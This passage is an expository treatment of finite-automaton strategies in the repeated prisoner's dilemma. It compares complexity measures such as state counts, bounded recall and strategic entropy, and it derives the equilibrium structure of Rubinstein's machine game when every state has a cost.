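In those examples the rules of the game fix what the player forgets, whereas a player who chooses a machine also chooses what to remember. Remembering more takes more states, and Osborne and Rubinstein note that a player who prefers fewer states, other things equal, may forget some of their own past actions even in equilibrium.

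A player who knows how the machine works can also infer some of the history that a state does not record. In state p₃, for example, the player can infer that the opponent defected three rounds ago and that the machine has defected in both rounds since. The player cannot make such an inference in state n, because the machine can reach n in several ways.

A player who only wants to carry out the plan loses nothing by forgetting. Kalai and Stanford observe that a strategy's complexity also equals the number of states in the smallest information system needed to implement it. A player following the three-round punisher needs to know only which of its four continuations applies. But a player who stopped in state n to reconsider whether the opponent deserved a longer punishment would need a record of earlier defections, which the machine does not keep. The machine game avoids this difficulty because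 each player chooses a machine once, before play begins.

### Whose plan is a strategy?

A full strategy includes instructions that a player will never use if they follow it. For example, a player who intends to cooperate in round 1 must also specify what they will do after defecting in round 1. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest explaining such instructions as the other players' beliefs about what this player would do, which the other players need to work out their own best choices.

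Reading part of a strategy as other players' beliefs makes it odd to say that a player "chooses a strategy", because players can choose their own actions but not what others believe. With three or more players, this reading also requires everyone else to hold the same beliefs about what a player would do after departing from the plan.

It also makes subgame perfection less convincing. Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate this with a chain store that has branches in many cities and faces a potential competitor in each one in turn. If a competitor enters, the store does better in that city by cooperating than by fighting. In the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, every competitor enters and the store cooperates with each one, whatever happened before. So a competitor who has watched the store fight many earlier entrants must still believe that it will cooperate this time. Osborne and Rubinstein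 find it more reasonable to expect a fight, especially if many cities remain.

Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, argues that the usual interpretation of a strategy does not match how game theorists use the term, and that this often causes confusion. He makes this case for games where players move more than once, games where they randomise, and games with limited memory. He endorses the view that an equilibrium strategy describes both a player's plan and the considerations that make it optimal.

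When two Grim players meet, both always cooperate, so neither ever enters the punishment state. That state explains why the other player does not defect, so it partly describes what the other player expects. How to treat such an unused threat becomes a serious problem once each state has a cost.

The interpretation also affects which states a model of a limited player should count. Osborne and Rubinstein warn that if strategies include beliefs, any restriction on strategies also restricts beliefs. The contrite machine, for example, enters state m only after the player's own mistake. If players sometimes make mistakes, they need m to recover, and it makes sense to count it as part of their memory. If they never do, m describes only what the opponent expects, and a cap or penalty on the number of states that included m would limit one player because of what another believes.

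The basic machine has no state for responding to the player's own mistakes. Osborne and Rubinstein use it for their work on complexity because they want a machine to match a plan of action "as it is usually understood". That is a sensible choice for studying how much a player has to remember, but the model cannot distinguish a player who would apologise after a mistake from one who would carry on as if nothing had happened.

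## Why states are counted, and what the count leaves out

The number of states measures how hard a rule is to follow if four claims hold:

1. The player has to carry out the rule as well as choose it.
2. Carrying it out means responding differently to different pasts, so the player has to keep some pasts apart.
3. Each class of pasts that the player keeps apart is a state.
4. States are costly, or a player can have only so many.

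A limit on the number of states may describe a device instead of a person. Ben-Porath (1991), in *Repeated Games with Finite Automata*, suggests that the players' own abilities may be unlimited, while the computers that carry out their strategies are limited.

The second and third claims follow from the earlier result that the smallest machine has one state for each different continuation. In *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games* (2014), Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass also treat a machine's state as what its player knows during the game. But the result about continuations shows only how many states a player needs. It gives no reason to think effort grows in step with that number, so the fourth claim is the most doubtful.

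### A fee for every state

Rubinstein defends the fourth claim by comparing states to things that need upkeep. Each state in the machine reduces the player's payoff by a small amount every round, however often the machine uses it. He calls this reduction the maintenance cost. If it were 0.01 per state, a Grim player facing another Grim player would get 3 per round and lose 0.02, half of it for a punishment state that the machine never enters. Rubinstein's own players count states only to break ties, which is the limiting case as the maintenance cost approaches zero.

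He calls the measure "very naive" and says economists still have considerable work to do on measures that suit their subject. In his view, the right measure depends on what the machine is supposed to represent.

In one of his interpretations, Rubinstein observes that social institutions, organisations and human abilities "degenerate or are readily discarded if they are not used regularly". The fee fits some of these cases well. For example, a government has to pay its army in peacetime and may cut it if war seems unlikely. The fee fits abilities less well. People forget a language if they don't speak it regularly, but in Rubinstein's model regular use does not lower a state's fee. The player drops an idle state because it adds nothing to the payoff, not because it has decayed.

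Some idle threats also seem to need no upkeep. Someone who would permanently stop lending money to a friend after one unpaid loan does not have to keep practising that response. Counting a state only in the rounds when the machine is in it would give all machines the same count, because a machine is in exactly one state in every round. A theorist could instead count the different states that a machine enters during the match. Two Grim players would then have a count of one each, and their threats would add nothing to it.

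### States, facts and arithmetic

A state describes everything the player remembers at one moment, which may include many separate facts. A player who copies what the opponent did ten rounds ago has to remember the opponent's last ten actions. These can occur in any combination, so the smallest machine has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 states. Copying the action from eleven rounds ago means remembering one more action, but it takes another 1,024 states. If a fixed amount is deducted from the player's payoff for each state, the eleventh action adds as much to the deduction as the first ten together. If the deduction is for each remembered action instead, the eleventh adds only a tenth as much as the first ten.

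A player who can do arithmetic may also need much less memory than the number of states suggests. Neyman and Okada (2009), in *Growth of strategy sets, entropy, and nonstationary bounded recall*, describe a family of strategies that switch permanently to another action once the opponent has taken a certain action more than k times. In the dilemma, such a player could forgive k defections and defect forever after the next one. Grim is the case k = 0. The machine needs k + 2 states, one for each number of defections from 0 to k and one for the punishment. Forgiving 98 defections takes 100 states, although a person could do it by keeping a tally.

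The number of states also doesn't reflect how regular a pattern is. A player needs 100 states to repeat 99 cooperations followed by one defection, and the same number to repeat an irregular sequence of 100 actions with no shorter repeating pattern. Most people would find the first sequence much easier to remember. Kolmogorov complexity, which Neyman and Okada mention as an alternative, reflects this difference because it is the length of the shortest program that produces the strategy. By this measure, the earlier rule of cooperating only in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on is also simple, even though no finite machine can play it.

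Counting states makes most sense for a player who cannot keep a tally or exploit a pattern and must learn a separate response for each situation.

### Watching the opponent

Two machines with the same number of states can differ in how closely the player must watch the opponent. One measure of this is transition complexity, the number of different pairs (q, q′) for which the machine can move directly from state q to state q′. If the machine moves from q to q′ after both C and D, the pair counts once.

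In the prisoner's dilemma, a state has one transition if the next state is the same whatever the opponent does, and two if it depends on the opponent's action. The total number of transitions is therefore the number of states plus the number of states in which the player has to watch the opponent.

The alternator, Grim and tit-for-tat all have two states, but the alternator has two transitions, Grim has three and tit-for-tat has four. The two measures can also rank machines in opposite orders. A machine that plays C, C, D in rotation has three states and three transitions, so it is more complex than tit-for-tat by states but less complex by transitions.

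In the prisoner's dilemma, a machine with m states has between m and 2m transitions, so whether a theory counts states or transitions matters little if it only puts a large cap on complexity. Ben-Porath shows that his main result, about players with machines of unequal size, holds for a wide class of measures. Roughly, a limit of n on one measure must imply a limit on the other that grows much more slowly than exponentially in n.

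If players use complexity to choose between machines with equal payoffs, a single transition can determine which machine they choose. Banks and Sundaram (1990), in *Repeated games, finite automata, and complexity*, show that taking transitions into account leaves far fewer equilibria.

Counting transitions still does not measure how often the player has to watch the opponent. Kupferman and her co-authors propose a measure from computer science called sensing cost, which reflects how much of a random input a machine has to read. Suppose the opponent chooses each action by tossing a fair coin. A tit-for-tat player has to watch in every round. The three-round punisher's player has to watch only in state n, which comes up in two rounds out of five on average. A Grim player soon sees a defection and never has to watch again, so the long-run sensing cost is zero. That figure depends heavily on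 the opponent, because a Grim player has to keep watching forever if the opponent always cooperates.

### Remembering only the last few rounds

Bavly and Peretz (2019), in *Limits of correlation*, name finite machines and bounded recall as the two most common models of limited complexity in repeated games. A player with a recall of m rounds can base an action only on the last m rounds. Under bounded recall, a strategy's complexity is the smallest m needed to carry it out.

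Neyman defines a strategy of this kind by a function f, which gives an action for every possible list of m action pairs. The player also needs an invented list to use at the start, before m rounds have taken place. If there are |A| possible action pairs in each round, a machine with |A|ᵐ states can carry out any such strategy:

- The machine has one state for each possible list of m action pairs.
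- It starts in the state for the invented list.
- In the state for list x, it plays f(x).
- If the opponent then plays b, the machine moves to the state for the list that drops the oldest pair from x and adds (f(x), b).

The dilemma has four action pairs, so this construction gives 4 states for a recall of one round, 64 for three rounds and 1,048,576 for ten. Many strategies need far fewer. For example, the three-round punisher needs a recall of three rounds but only four states. Its player can use their own last three actions to work out how far the punishment has gone, and it is over if all three were defections.

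Neyman notes that some theorists let players recall only the opponent's actions. No fixed number of recalled rounds is then enough to play Grim, because the opponent's only defection may have happened any number of rounds ago. A Grim player who also recalls their own actions needs to recall only the last round, because their own action in that round shows whether the punishment has begun.

So every strategy with bounded recall has a finite machine, but some finite machines carry out strategies that no bounded recall can. One example is a machine that answers every second defection with one round of defection:

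| State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| e: even number of defections so far | C | e | o |
| o: odd number of defections so far | C | o | r |
| r: the opponent has just completed a pair of defections | D | e | o |

A player who recalls only the last m rounds cannot carry out the machine's strategy, however large m is, as two histories of m + 1 rounds show. In the first, the opponent cooperates for m rounds and then defects. The second is the same except that the opponent also defects in round 1. The machine cooperates throughout both histories, so their last m rounds are identical. But it cooperates after the first history and defects after the second, so the player has to remember a first defection however long ago it happened.

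In a similar example from Ben-Porath, the player punishes a first-round defection forever but punishes a later one only until the opponent cooperates again. He points out that this strategy is intuitively simple but infinitely complex if complexity means length of recall. He thinks the advantage of a machine is that the player can choose which information to keep. People can often remember one important event after forgetting everything around it, which supports his view. But a machine never loses the information its state records, whereas people do forget. Bounded recall allows for forgetting, but assumes that people always forget the oldest events first.

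The table below compares the measures, with recall covering both players' actions.

| Strategy | States | Transitions | Rounds of recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Alternate between C and D | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Grim | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Tit-for-tat | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Answer every second defection | 3 | 6 | no finite number |
| Three-round punisher | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Forgive 98 defections, then defect forever | 100 | 199 | no finite number |

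Researchers still use the number of rounds a player remembers as a measure. *Can I Afford to Remember Less Than You?* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, reports that, under certain conditions, a player can do as well as possible while remembering fewer rounds than the opponent.

### Adding up evidence

A perceptron is a simple model of a decision that depends on many pieces of evidence. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. If the inputs are the opponent's past actions, the player can defect when the total is above the threshold and cooperate otherwise. Theorists can measure complexity by counting the inputs or, when several perceptrons feed into one another, by counting the perceptrons.

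Suppose a perceptron gives each past defection a weight of 1 and each cooperation a weight of 0, and defects once the total exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0, the rule is Grim. With a threshold of 98, the player forgives 98 defections. The two rules have 2 and 100 states as Moore machines, but as perceptrons they differ only in the threshold.

If cooperations have a weight of −1 instead, a threshold of 0 makes the player defect whenever the opponent has defected more often than cooperated. *Bounded Rationality of Restricted Turing Machines* uses this rule to show the limits of finite automata. A pushdown automaton can play it because it adds an unbounded stack of symbols to a finite machine. A perceptron avoids needing infinitely many states only because the measure excludes the effort of storing past actions or a running total.

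There are also simple machines that a single perceptron cannot imitate if it reads only the opponent's actions. One is the machine that answers every second defection. Let w₁, w₂ and w₃ be the weights on defections in the first three rounds, with cooperations counting as zero, and consider what the player should do in round 4:

- After D, C, D and after C, D, D, the player should defect, so w₁ + w₃ and w₂ + w₃ must both be above the threshold.
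- After C, C, D and after D, D, D, the player should cooperate, so w₃ and w₁ + w₂ + w₃ must both be at or below it.

Both pairs of totals add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₃. This sum would have to be more than twice the threshold and also no more than twice the threshold, which is impossible. So machines and perceptrons can each play some rules that the other cannot.

### The cost of being unpredictable

The measures so far describe deterministic rules. For players who randomise, Abraham Neyman and Daijiro Okada introduced strategic entropy in *Strategic Entropy and Complexity in Repeated Games* (1999). It measures how uncertain an opponent can be about the course of play if they know the player's strategy but not how the random choices will turn out.

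The entropy of a random outcome with probabilities p₁, p₂, … is

−(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …),

measured in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. As Neyman and Okada (2000), in *Repeated Games with Bounded Entropy*, define it, the strategic entropy of a strategy over n rounds is the highest entropy of the first n rounds of play that any non-random strategy of the opponent can produce.

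For example, suppose a player tosses a coin before the game to choose between Grim and tit-for-tat. If the opponent always cooperates, both strategies always cooperate too, so there is no uncertainty about the play. But an opponent who defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2 finds out in round 3 which strategy the player chose. The strategic entropy is therefore one bit for any game of at least three rounds.

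Every deterministic rule has a strategic entropy of zero, even if it needs a million states. A one-state machine that tosses a fair coin in every round has an entropy of n bits over n rounds. Neyman and Okada interpret strategic entropy as the burden of randomising, which is different from the burden of remembering. The two are connected, because a player who draws at random from machines with at most m states can achieve an entropy of at most order m log m. For two-state machines in the dilemma, the 26 different plans counted earlier limit the entropy to log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits.

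Neyman and Okada also find that strategic entropy can be low even when a strategy occasionally requires a lot of randomization. Suppose a player cooperates in round 1 with probability 1/100. If they cooperate, they toss a coin in each of the next 1,000 rounds. Otherwise they always defect. The strategic entropy is only about 10 bits, because the coin tosses are so unlikely. Neyman and Okada therefore define another version, the highest entropy that the rest of the game can have after any history that might occur, which is 1,000 bits here. Rubinstein's fee raises the same question of whether a player should pay for a capacity they will probably never need.

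### Turing machines and a charge for computation

A Turing machine has a finite set of internal states and an unlimited tape that it can write to and read from, so it can keep a tally, do arithmetic or search through possibilities. *On Play by Means of Computing Machines* (Megiddo and Wigderson, 1986) studies the repeated prisoner's dilemma played by such machines. Since a Turing machine can store information on its tape, the number of internal states does not show how much it remembers. A theorist may prefer to measure its running time, the amount of tape it uses or the length of its program.

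Fortnow and Whang, in *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, call finite automata "a very weak form of computation" and point out that people in business and finance often use powerful computers. They compare four sets of strategies, each strictly larger than the next:

- all strategies
- strategies that some Turing machine can compute
- strategies that some Turing machine can compute in polynomial time
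- strategies that finite machines can carry out

A rule runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes before each move grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of rounds so far. The rule that compares how many times the opponent has defected and cooperated easily meets this condition, although it needs infinitely many states.

In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) let each player choose a Turing machine and make payoffs depend on how complex the machines are as well as on the players' actions. Complexity can mean running time, memory or number of states, so Rubinstein's fee is a special case. It can also depend on the input. In one example, a player gets $2 for correctly judging whether a given number is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer, and gets $1 for declining to answer. A small number is worth checking, but for a large enough number the cost of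 the calculation exceeds the possible gain. The number of states does not capture this difficulty of calculation. Like Rubinstein, Halpern and Pass assume that the players already know which machine is best, so finding it does not reduce their payoffs.

Halpern and Pass's treatment of the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how much the choice of complexity measure can matter. Each player's machine receives the opponent's previous action as input before every move. Tit-for-tat only has to repeat this input, so Halpern and Pass count it as using no memory. They subtract a small amount α from the payoff of any player whose machine uses memory.

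Suppose both players use tit-for-tat for a known number of rounds, N. A player could gain 2 by defecting in the last round, but would have to count the rounds to know when it came. With a discount factor of δ, the gain is worth 2δᴺ at the start of the game. Halpern and Pass show that two tit-for-tat players are in equilibrium if the charge for counting, α, is at least 2δᴺ, δ is above 1/2 and N is above 2. At δ = 0.9, a charge of 0.02 is enough for any game of 44 rounds or more.

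With Rubinstein's fee, two tit-for-tat players are not in equilibrium even in the infinite game because, like two Grim players, they never use the state that defects. The strategy is the same in both models, but only Rubinstein's charges a fee for remembering the opponent's last action.

Halpern and Pass suggest testing their assumption by showing players how many rounds remain and seeing whether they behave differently. If they do, keeping track of the round number may take effort. Halpern and Pass mention that competitive swimmers use counters that show how many laps are left.

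Subtracting a penalty for computation from players' payoffs can also leave a game with no equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, suppose that randomising carries a larger penalty than making a definite choice. Against any strategy, some definite choice does at least as well as randising before penalties and carries a smaller penalty, so nobody randomises in equilibrium. But if both players make definite choices, at least one could do better by switching.

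Halpern and Pass admit that their framework can explain almost anything. A theorist can turn any strategy that a Turing machine can compute into an equilibrium by penalizing every alternative heavily enough. They reply that people do stick to strategies they know are not the best because switching takes effort. That is plausible, but it explains a particular choice only if there is evidence of the effort besides the choice itself. The number of states is a cruder measure, but a theorist can calculate it from the strategy alone, before seeing how anyone plays.

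## When every state has a cost

In the machine game, two players simultaneously choose one finite machine each before play begins, and the machines then play the infinitely repeated game. Each player wants a high payoff and a small machine. Osborne and Rubinstein suggest that players may prefer a small machine because a complex plan is more likely to break down, is harder to learn and may take longer to carry out.

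Player 1 prefers one pair of machines to another if it brings player 1 a higher payoff with the same number of states, or the same payoff with fewer states. Player 2's preferences work in the same way. This leaves open how much payoff a player would give up to save a state, and the literature mostly uses two special cases:

- With a charge per state, a player with payoff U and a machine of m states ends up with U − γm, where γ is the charge.
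- With lexicographic preferences, a player always takes the higher payoff, and counts states only when payoffs are equal.

Suppose a player can get a payoff of 2.900 with a two-state machine or 2.901 with a fifty-state machine. A player with lexicographic preferences chooses the fifty-state machine. A player who loses 0.001 in payoff per state compares 2.898 with 2.851 and chooses the two-state machine.

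### Two Grim players drop their threats

When two Grim machines play each other, neither reaches its defecting state, so player 1 can switch to the one-state machine that always cooperates and still get 3 in every round. Two Grim machines are therefore not in equilibrium, whether the players have lexicographic preferences or lose any positive amount of payoff per state.

Once player 1 always cooperates, player 2 can defect in every round without being punished and get 5 instead of 3, also with one state. Player 1 then does better by defecting too, and two players who always defect are in equilibrium, with one state and a payoff of 1 each. In his later survey, Rubinstein describes this as a story in which the players try one pair of machines after another. In the model they choose only once, so the story serves to check that each earlier pair gives at least one player a reason to change.

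Player 1 can drop the threat because a Nash equilibrium requires each player to take the other's machine as given. Player 2's machine cooperates as long as player 1's does, whether or not player 1's machine can punish. The threat gave player 2 a reason to choose that machine, but player 1 gains nothing from keeping the threat once player 2 has chosen.

Two Grim players can fail an equilibrium test even when their machines carry no complexity cost. *Nash equilibrium when players account for the complexity of their forecasts* (Eliaz, 2003) attaches the cost to a player's forecast of the opponent. In the game of chicken, where mutual defection is the worst outcome for both, a player would cooperate whether they expected the opponent to play Grim or to always defect. The second forecast is simpler, so two Grim players fail Eliaz's equilibrium test in that game.

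### How large a machine can be in equilibrium

The argument against Grim applies to any machine with a state it never enters. The player can delete that state without changing how the game is played, so in equilibrium both machines enter each of their states at least once.

There is also a limit on how many states a player can have a use for. Suppose the opponent's machine has m states, with output function f and transition function τ. Everything the opponent will do from now on depends on the current state of that machine and on what the player does next. Let V(q) be the most the player can get from the moment the opponent's machine is in state q, and let u(a, b) be the player's payoff in one round when the opponent plays a and the player plays b. Then

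V(q) = the maximum over b of (1 − δ)u(f(q), b) + δV(τ(q, b)).

For each state q, some action b\*(q) achieves this maximum. The player loses nothing by choosing the same action every time the opponent's machine returns to q, so the following machine is a best reply:

- It has one state for each of the opponent's m states, and starts in the copy of the opponent's starting state.
- In the copy of q, it plays b\*(q).
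- It then moves to the copy of τ(q, b\*(q)), whatever the opponent does.

Because the player knows the opponent's machine, the player's own machine can stay in step with it without observing its moves. A best reply to an m-state machine therefore never needs more than m states, even if the alternatives include strategies that no finite machine can carry out.

In equilibrium, player 2's machine never has more states than player 1's, because the extra states would add cost and could not raise player 2's payoff. The same holds with the players reversed, so both machines have the same number of states. Kalai and Stanford found a similar equality in a model without costs. The argument works only for two players. A third player whose actions affected no one's payoff would use one state, however many the others had.

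It also follows that neither player accepts a lower payoff to use fewer states. Both machines have m states, and m states are enough to earn the highest payoff available against the other machine. A player who was getting less could switch to the copying machine and get more without adding a state. Every equilibrium of the machine game is therefore also an equilibrium of the ordinary repeated game, and adding a cost per state can only remove equilibria.

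The copying machine cannot deter the opponent from defecting, because its transitions ignore what the opponent does. An equilibrium machine has to deter defection with the same number of states, so after a defection it must move to states it already uses for something else.

### Why the players change their actions together

Osborne and Rubinstein illustrate the next restriction with a pair of machines that first defect together for at least two rounds and then repeat this cycle:

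| Round of the cycle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | C | C | C | D |
| Player 2 | C | C | D | C |
| Payoffs | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 |

If either player departs from the cycle, the other's machine returns to its starting state and the mutual defection begins again. Every state is in use, both machines are the same size, and patient players are in equilibrium in the ordinary repeated game. But player 1 needs separate states for the three rounds of cooperation only to know when to defect. Since player 2 defects just before then, player 1 can replace the three states with one that cooperates until player 2 defects and then moves to the defecting state. The play is unchanged, and player 1 uses two fewer states.

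With the smaller machine, player 1 no longer checks that player 2 defects at the right time. Player 2 could respond by never defecting, and player 1's machine would then keep cooperating. Player 2 would average 3 instead of 2.75.

Osborne and Rubinstein compare this to two paratroopers. One has to jump after counting to 100, and the other after counting to 101. If the second one counts too, she can check whether the first is jumping on time. But counting is hard work when they are tense, and she can avoid it by watching the first paratrooper and jumping straight after him. If she isn't counting, the first can stay in the plane without being caught.

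In general, if one player takes the same action in two rounds of an equilibrium, the other player's action is also the same in both rounds. Osborne and Rubinstein's proof, based on Piccione's *Finite automata equilibria with discounting* (1992), shows that a player who broke this rule could manage with a smaller machine.

Suppose player 2 plays the same action b in two rounds, while player 1 plays different actions in them. Player 1's machine must be in different states in those rounds. Call them q and r. Player 2 is already getting the highest possible payoff, so b is a best action against both q and r. Now take the copying machine for player 2 and merge the copies of q and r into one state:

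- In the merged state, player 2 plays b.
- If player 1 has just played the action that belongs to q, player 2's machine moves to the copy of the state that follows q.
- If player 1 has just played the action that belongs to r, it moves to the copy of the state that follows r.

This machine gets the highest possible payoff with m − 1 states, so player 2 would prefer it to any machine with m states. But player 2's machine in the supposed equilibrium has m states, so the players cannot have been in equilibrium.

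Rubinstein's 1986 paper gives an earlier form of the argument. It describes player 1's change of action as a "free" service to player 2, who can use it instead of counting.

The rule depends on what counts as a different action. If the players had two ways of cooperating with identical payoffs, one player could switch between them whenever the other switched between cooperating and defecting, and the rule would no longer exclude the cycle above. *Finite automata equilibria with discounting* shows that duplicating actions like this restores the whole folk theorem when the cost of complexity is minimal.

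### No state appears twice in a cycle

Two machines with m states each can pass through up to m² different pairs of states before repeating one, but in equilibrium they pass through exactly m. Each machine enters every state once, either in the introductory phase or in the first cycle, and from then on each state in the cycle recurs once per cycle.

To see why, consider the first round in which either machine returns to an earlier state. Suppose that in that round player 1's machine returns to the state it was in at round s.

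Player 1 now repeats the action from round s, so player 2 must do the same. Player 1's machine then has the same state and input as in round s, so it moves to the same next state. The same reasoning applies in each following round, so the machine repeats everything it has done since round s. It will never enter a new state, and since it has no idle states, it must already have used all its states, one in each round so far.

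Player 2's machine has the same number of states and has also been in a different one in every round, so it too has no new states left and must return to an old one. If it returned to its state from some round later than s, it would never again use its state from round s. But the actions from now on are the same as the actions from round s onwards, so player 2 could have gone straight to the later state at round s, produced the same play, and done without its state from round s. If player 2's machine returned to a state from before round s, player 1 could drop a state in the same way. So both machines return to their states from round s.

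The number of states in each machine therefore equals the length of the introductory phase plus the length of the cycle. An agreement with a cycle of twenty rounds requires each player's machine to have at least twenty states, even if most of those rounds have the same outcome. Anyone who knows both machines can also tell from the state of one which state the other is in.

### What remains of the prisoner's dilemma

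Because the players must change actions together, very few combinations of outcomes are possible when each has only two actions. If (C, C) and (C, D) both occurred, player 1 would play C both times while player 2 changed actions. The same is true of any two outcomes that share a row or, with the players' roles reversed, a column of the matrix. So equilibrium play uses only (C, C) and (D, D), or only (C, D) and (D, C).

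The lopsided agreement from the folk theorem is no longer an equilibrium. In that agreement, player 2 cooperates in every round, while player 1 cooperates for two rounds and then defects for two.

Without a cost for states, patient players can reach any pair of average payoffs in a four-sided region with corners at (1, 1), (4⅓, 1), (3, 3) and (1, 4⅓). With the cost, only two line segments in that region remain:

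- If play uses (C, C) and (D, D), both players get the same average, somewhere from 1 to 3.
- If play uses (C, D) and (D, C), the two averages add up to 5, and each player gets more than 1.

The segments cross at (2.5, 2.5). *The Structure of Nash Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Rubinstein and Abreu, 1988) shows that this pattern holds for all symmetric games with two actions per player, with long-run average payoffs and lexicographic preferences. All equilibrium payoffs lie on one of the two diagonals of the payoff matrix, and players can always attain those on the main diagonal, which here runs from mutual defection to mutual cooperation.

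### Cooperation after a display of punishment

Mutual cooperation is possible if the players put the punishment to use. Osborne and Rubinstein give a four-state machine that starts in p₁:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| p₁ | D | p₁ | p₂ |
| p₂ | D | p₁ | p₃ |
| p₃ | D | p₁ | r |
| r | C | r | p₁ |

Two copies of this machine defect together for three rounds and then cooperate forever. If either player later defects, the other's machine goes back to p₁.

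A player who defects when the opponent is in r gets 5, followed by three rounds of at most 1, after which the opponent is back in r. Cooperating over the same four rounds brings 3 each time. Defecting is worse if

5 + δ + δ² + δ³ < 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + 3δ³,

which simplifies to δ + δ² + δ³ > 1. This holds when δ is above about 0.544.

The table below covers every state of the opponent's machine at δ = 0.9. Each figure is the player's total payoff from taking the action once and playing optimally afterwards.

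| Opponent's state | Defect | Cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| p₁ | 2.46 | 2.21 |
| p₂ | 2.62 | 2.21 |
| p₃ | 2.80 | 2.21 |
| r | 2.71 | 3.00 |

The best plan is to defect in the first three states and cooperate in r, as the machine does.

The player must also have no way to get the same payoff with fewer states. To cooperate when the opponent is in r, a player must have defected in the previous three rounds and seen the opponent defect in each. If the player's machine were in the same state in two of those rounds, it would keep repeating itself and never reach the cooperating state at the right moment. So the player needs three states for defecting and a fourth for cooperating.

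With fewer than four states, the best a player can do is always defect. This gives the repeating payoffs 1, 1, 1, 5, worth about 1.85 at δ = 0.9, compared with 2.46 for the four-state machine. A player with lexicographic preferences therefore keeps all four states. A player charged for each state would lose 0.61 in payoff by switching but save three states, so the pair stays in equilibrium as long as the charge is below about 0.20 per state.

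Osborne and Rubinstein describe the opening as a display of the ability to punish, and Hernández and Solan describe it as a signal of strength. Taken literally, the display conveys no information, because in equilibrium each player's choice is already a best reply to the other's machine. It makes the punishing states necessary, because each machine moves towards cooperation only after three defections in a row, so a player without three defecting states can never reach cooperation.

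The machine must therefore require those defections from its opponent. Suppose it instead went from p₁ to p₂, p₃ and r whatever the opponent did, like the three-round punisher. A player who always cooperated would then lose something in the first three rounds but still reach mutual cooperation. Because the first three rounds don't affect the long-run average, that player would get 3 with a single state and have no reason to keep the other three.

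The opening run of defection can vary in length. If both machines start with k rounds of defection and repeat them after any later defection, the condition becomes δ + δ² + … + δᵏ > 1.

| Rounds of defection at the start | States | δ must be above | Payoff to each player at δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | impossible | – |
| 2 | 3 | 0.618 | 2.62 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.544 | 2.46 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.519 | 2.31 |

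A longer display deters less patient players but wastes more rounds. A one-round display, which takes two states, is never enough in this matrix, because a player who always defects against it gets 1 and 5 in turn. That averages 3, the same as cooperation, and takes only one state. Rubinstein's later survey does use the two-state version, with a "Showoff" state followed by a "Cooperative" one. It works there because a lone defector gets only 4, so defecting gains 1 in one round and loses 2 in the next.

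Players can also mix cooperation and defection in the cycle. Osborne and Rubinstein report that, for any numbers of (C, C) and (D, D) rounds, sufficiently patient players have an equilibrium with a cycle made up of those rounds. For a cycle with one of each, they use a five-state machine that defects three times and then repeats D, C. Repeating C, D instead would not work, because the third opening state and the defecting state in the cycle would both defect and then move on to cooperation. A player could drop one and use the other in both places.

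### Taking turns

The players can avoid the wasted opening by taking turns to defect. Both use the same two states:

| State | Action | Next state if opponent plays C | Next state if opponent plays D |
|---|---|---|---|
| take | D | give | take |
| give | C | take | take |

Player 1 starts in "take" and player 2 in "give". The outcomes alternate between (D, C) and (C, D), and each player averages 2.5.

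Osborne and Rubinstein suggest thinking of each cooperation as a gift. A player whose turn it is to give moves on to "take" whether or not the other accepts. But a player whose turn it is to receive stays in "take" until the gift arrives.

A player who is due to give gets 0 now, 5 in the next round, then 0 again, and so on, for a discounted average of 5δ/(1 + δ) per round. By refusing to give, the player would get 1 in every round, because the opponent would never leave "take". Giving is better if 5δ/(1 + δ) > 1, which means δ > 1/4. When the opponent is giving, the player gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating, and the opponent's next state is the same either way. A one-state machine must either always cooperate or always defect, and both earn less than taking turns. So the pair is in equilibrium whenever δ is above 1/4.

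Taking turns requires much less patience than the four-state machine and remains stable at higher charges. At δ = 0.9, the players keep their second state for any charge below about 0.95. Player 1, who takes first, gets 2.63 and player 2 gets 2.37, while the four-state machine gives each of them 2.46. The four-state machine's three rounds of mutual defection lower payoffs so much at this discount factor that taking turns gives the players a slightly higher combined payoff, even though they never cooperate at the same time.

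The players can take unequal numbers of turns defecting while the other cooperates. If player 1 takes n₁ turns and player 2 then takes n₂, player i averages 5nᵢ/(n₁ + n₂). Patient players have an equilibrium of this kind whenever both averages are above 1. With three turns for player 1 and one for player 2, they average 3.75 and 1.25 and need four states each. A ratio of four to one fails because player 2 would average exactly 1 and could get that by always defecting.

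Neither machine has a state that exists only for punishment. A player punishes by staying in "take", a state the machine needs anyway. Rubinstein's 1986 paper concludes that when states have a cost, players can sustain threats only if the punishment uses states that they also use in normal play.

### If players can drop states during play

Rubinstein's 1986 paper and the 1988 paper with Abreu differ on whether mutual cooperation can last. In the 1988 model the players fix their machines at the start. In the 1986 model they may also change them later, and Rubinstein requires that neither player would want to do so at any point as the game unfolds. He calls a pair of machines with this property a semi-perfect equilibrium. He uses long-run averages, lexicographic preferences and slightly different payoffs:

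| | Rubinstein's payoffs | The same, plus 1 | The matrix used here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 each | 3 each | 3 each |
| Both defect | 0 each | 1 each | 1 each |
| Lone defector | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Player who cooperated alone | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Average from taking equal turns | 1 each | 2 each | 2.5 each |

Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change anyone's choices, so the only real difference is that a lone defector gets 4 instead of 5.

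Two players with the four-state machine are not in semi-perfect equilibrium. After round 1, neither expects to enter p₁ again, so each can drop it and avoid its cost in every later round. By round 4 the players need only r. They are then in the same position as two players who always cooperate, and either can gain by defecting.

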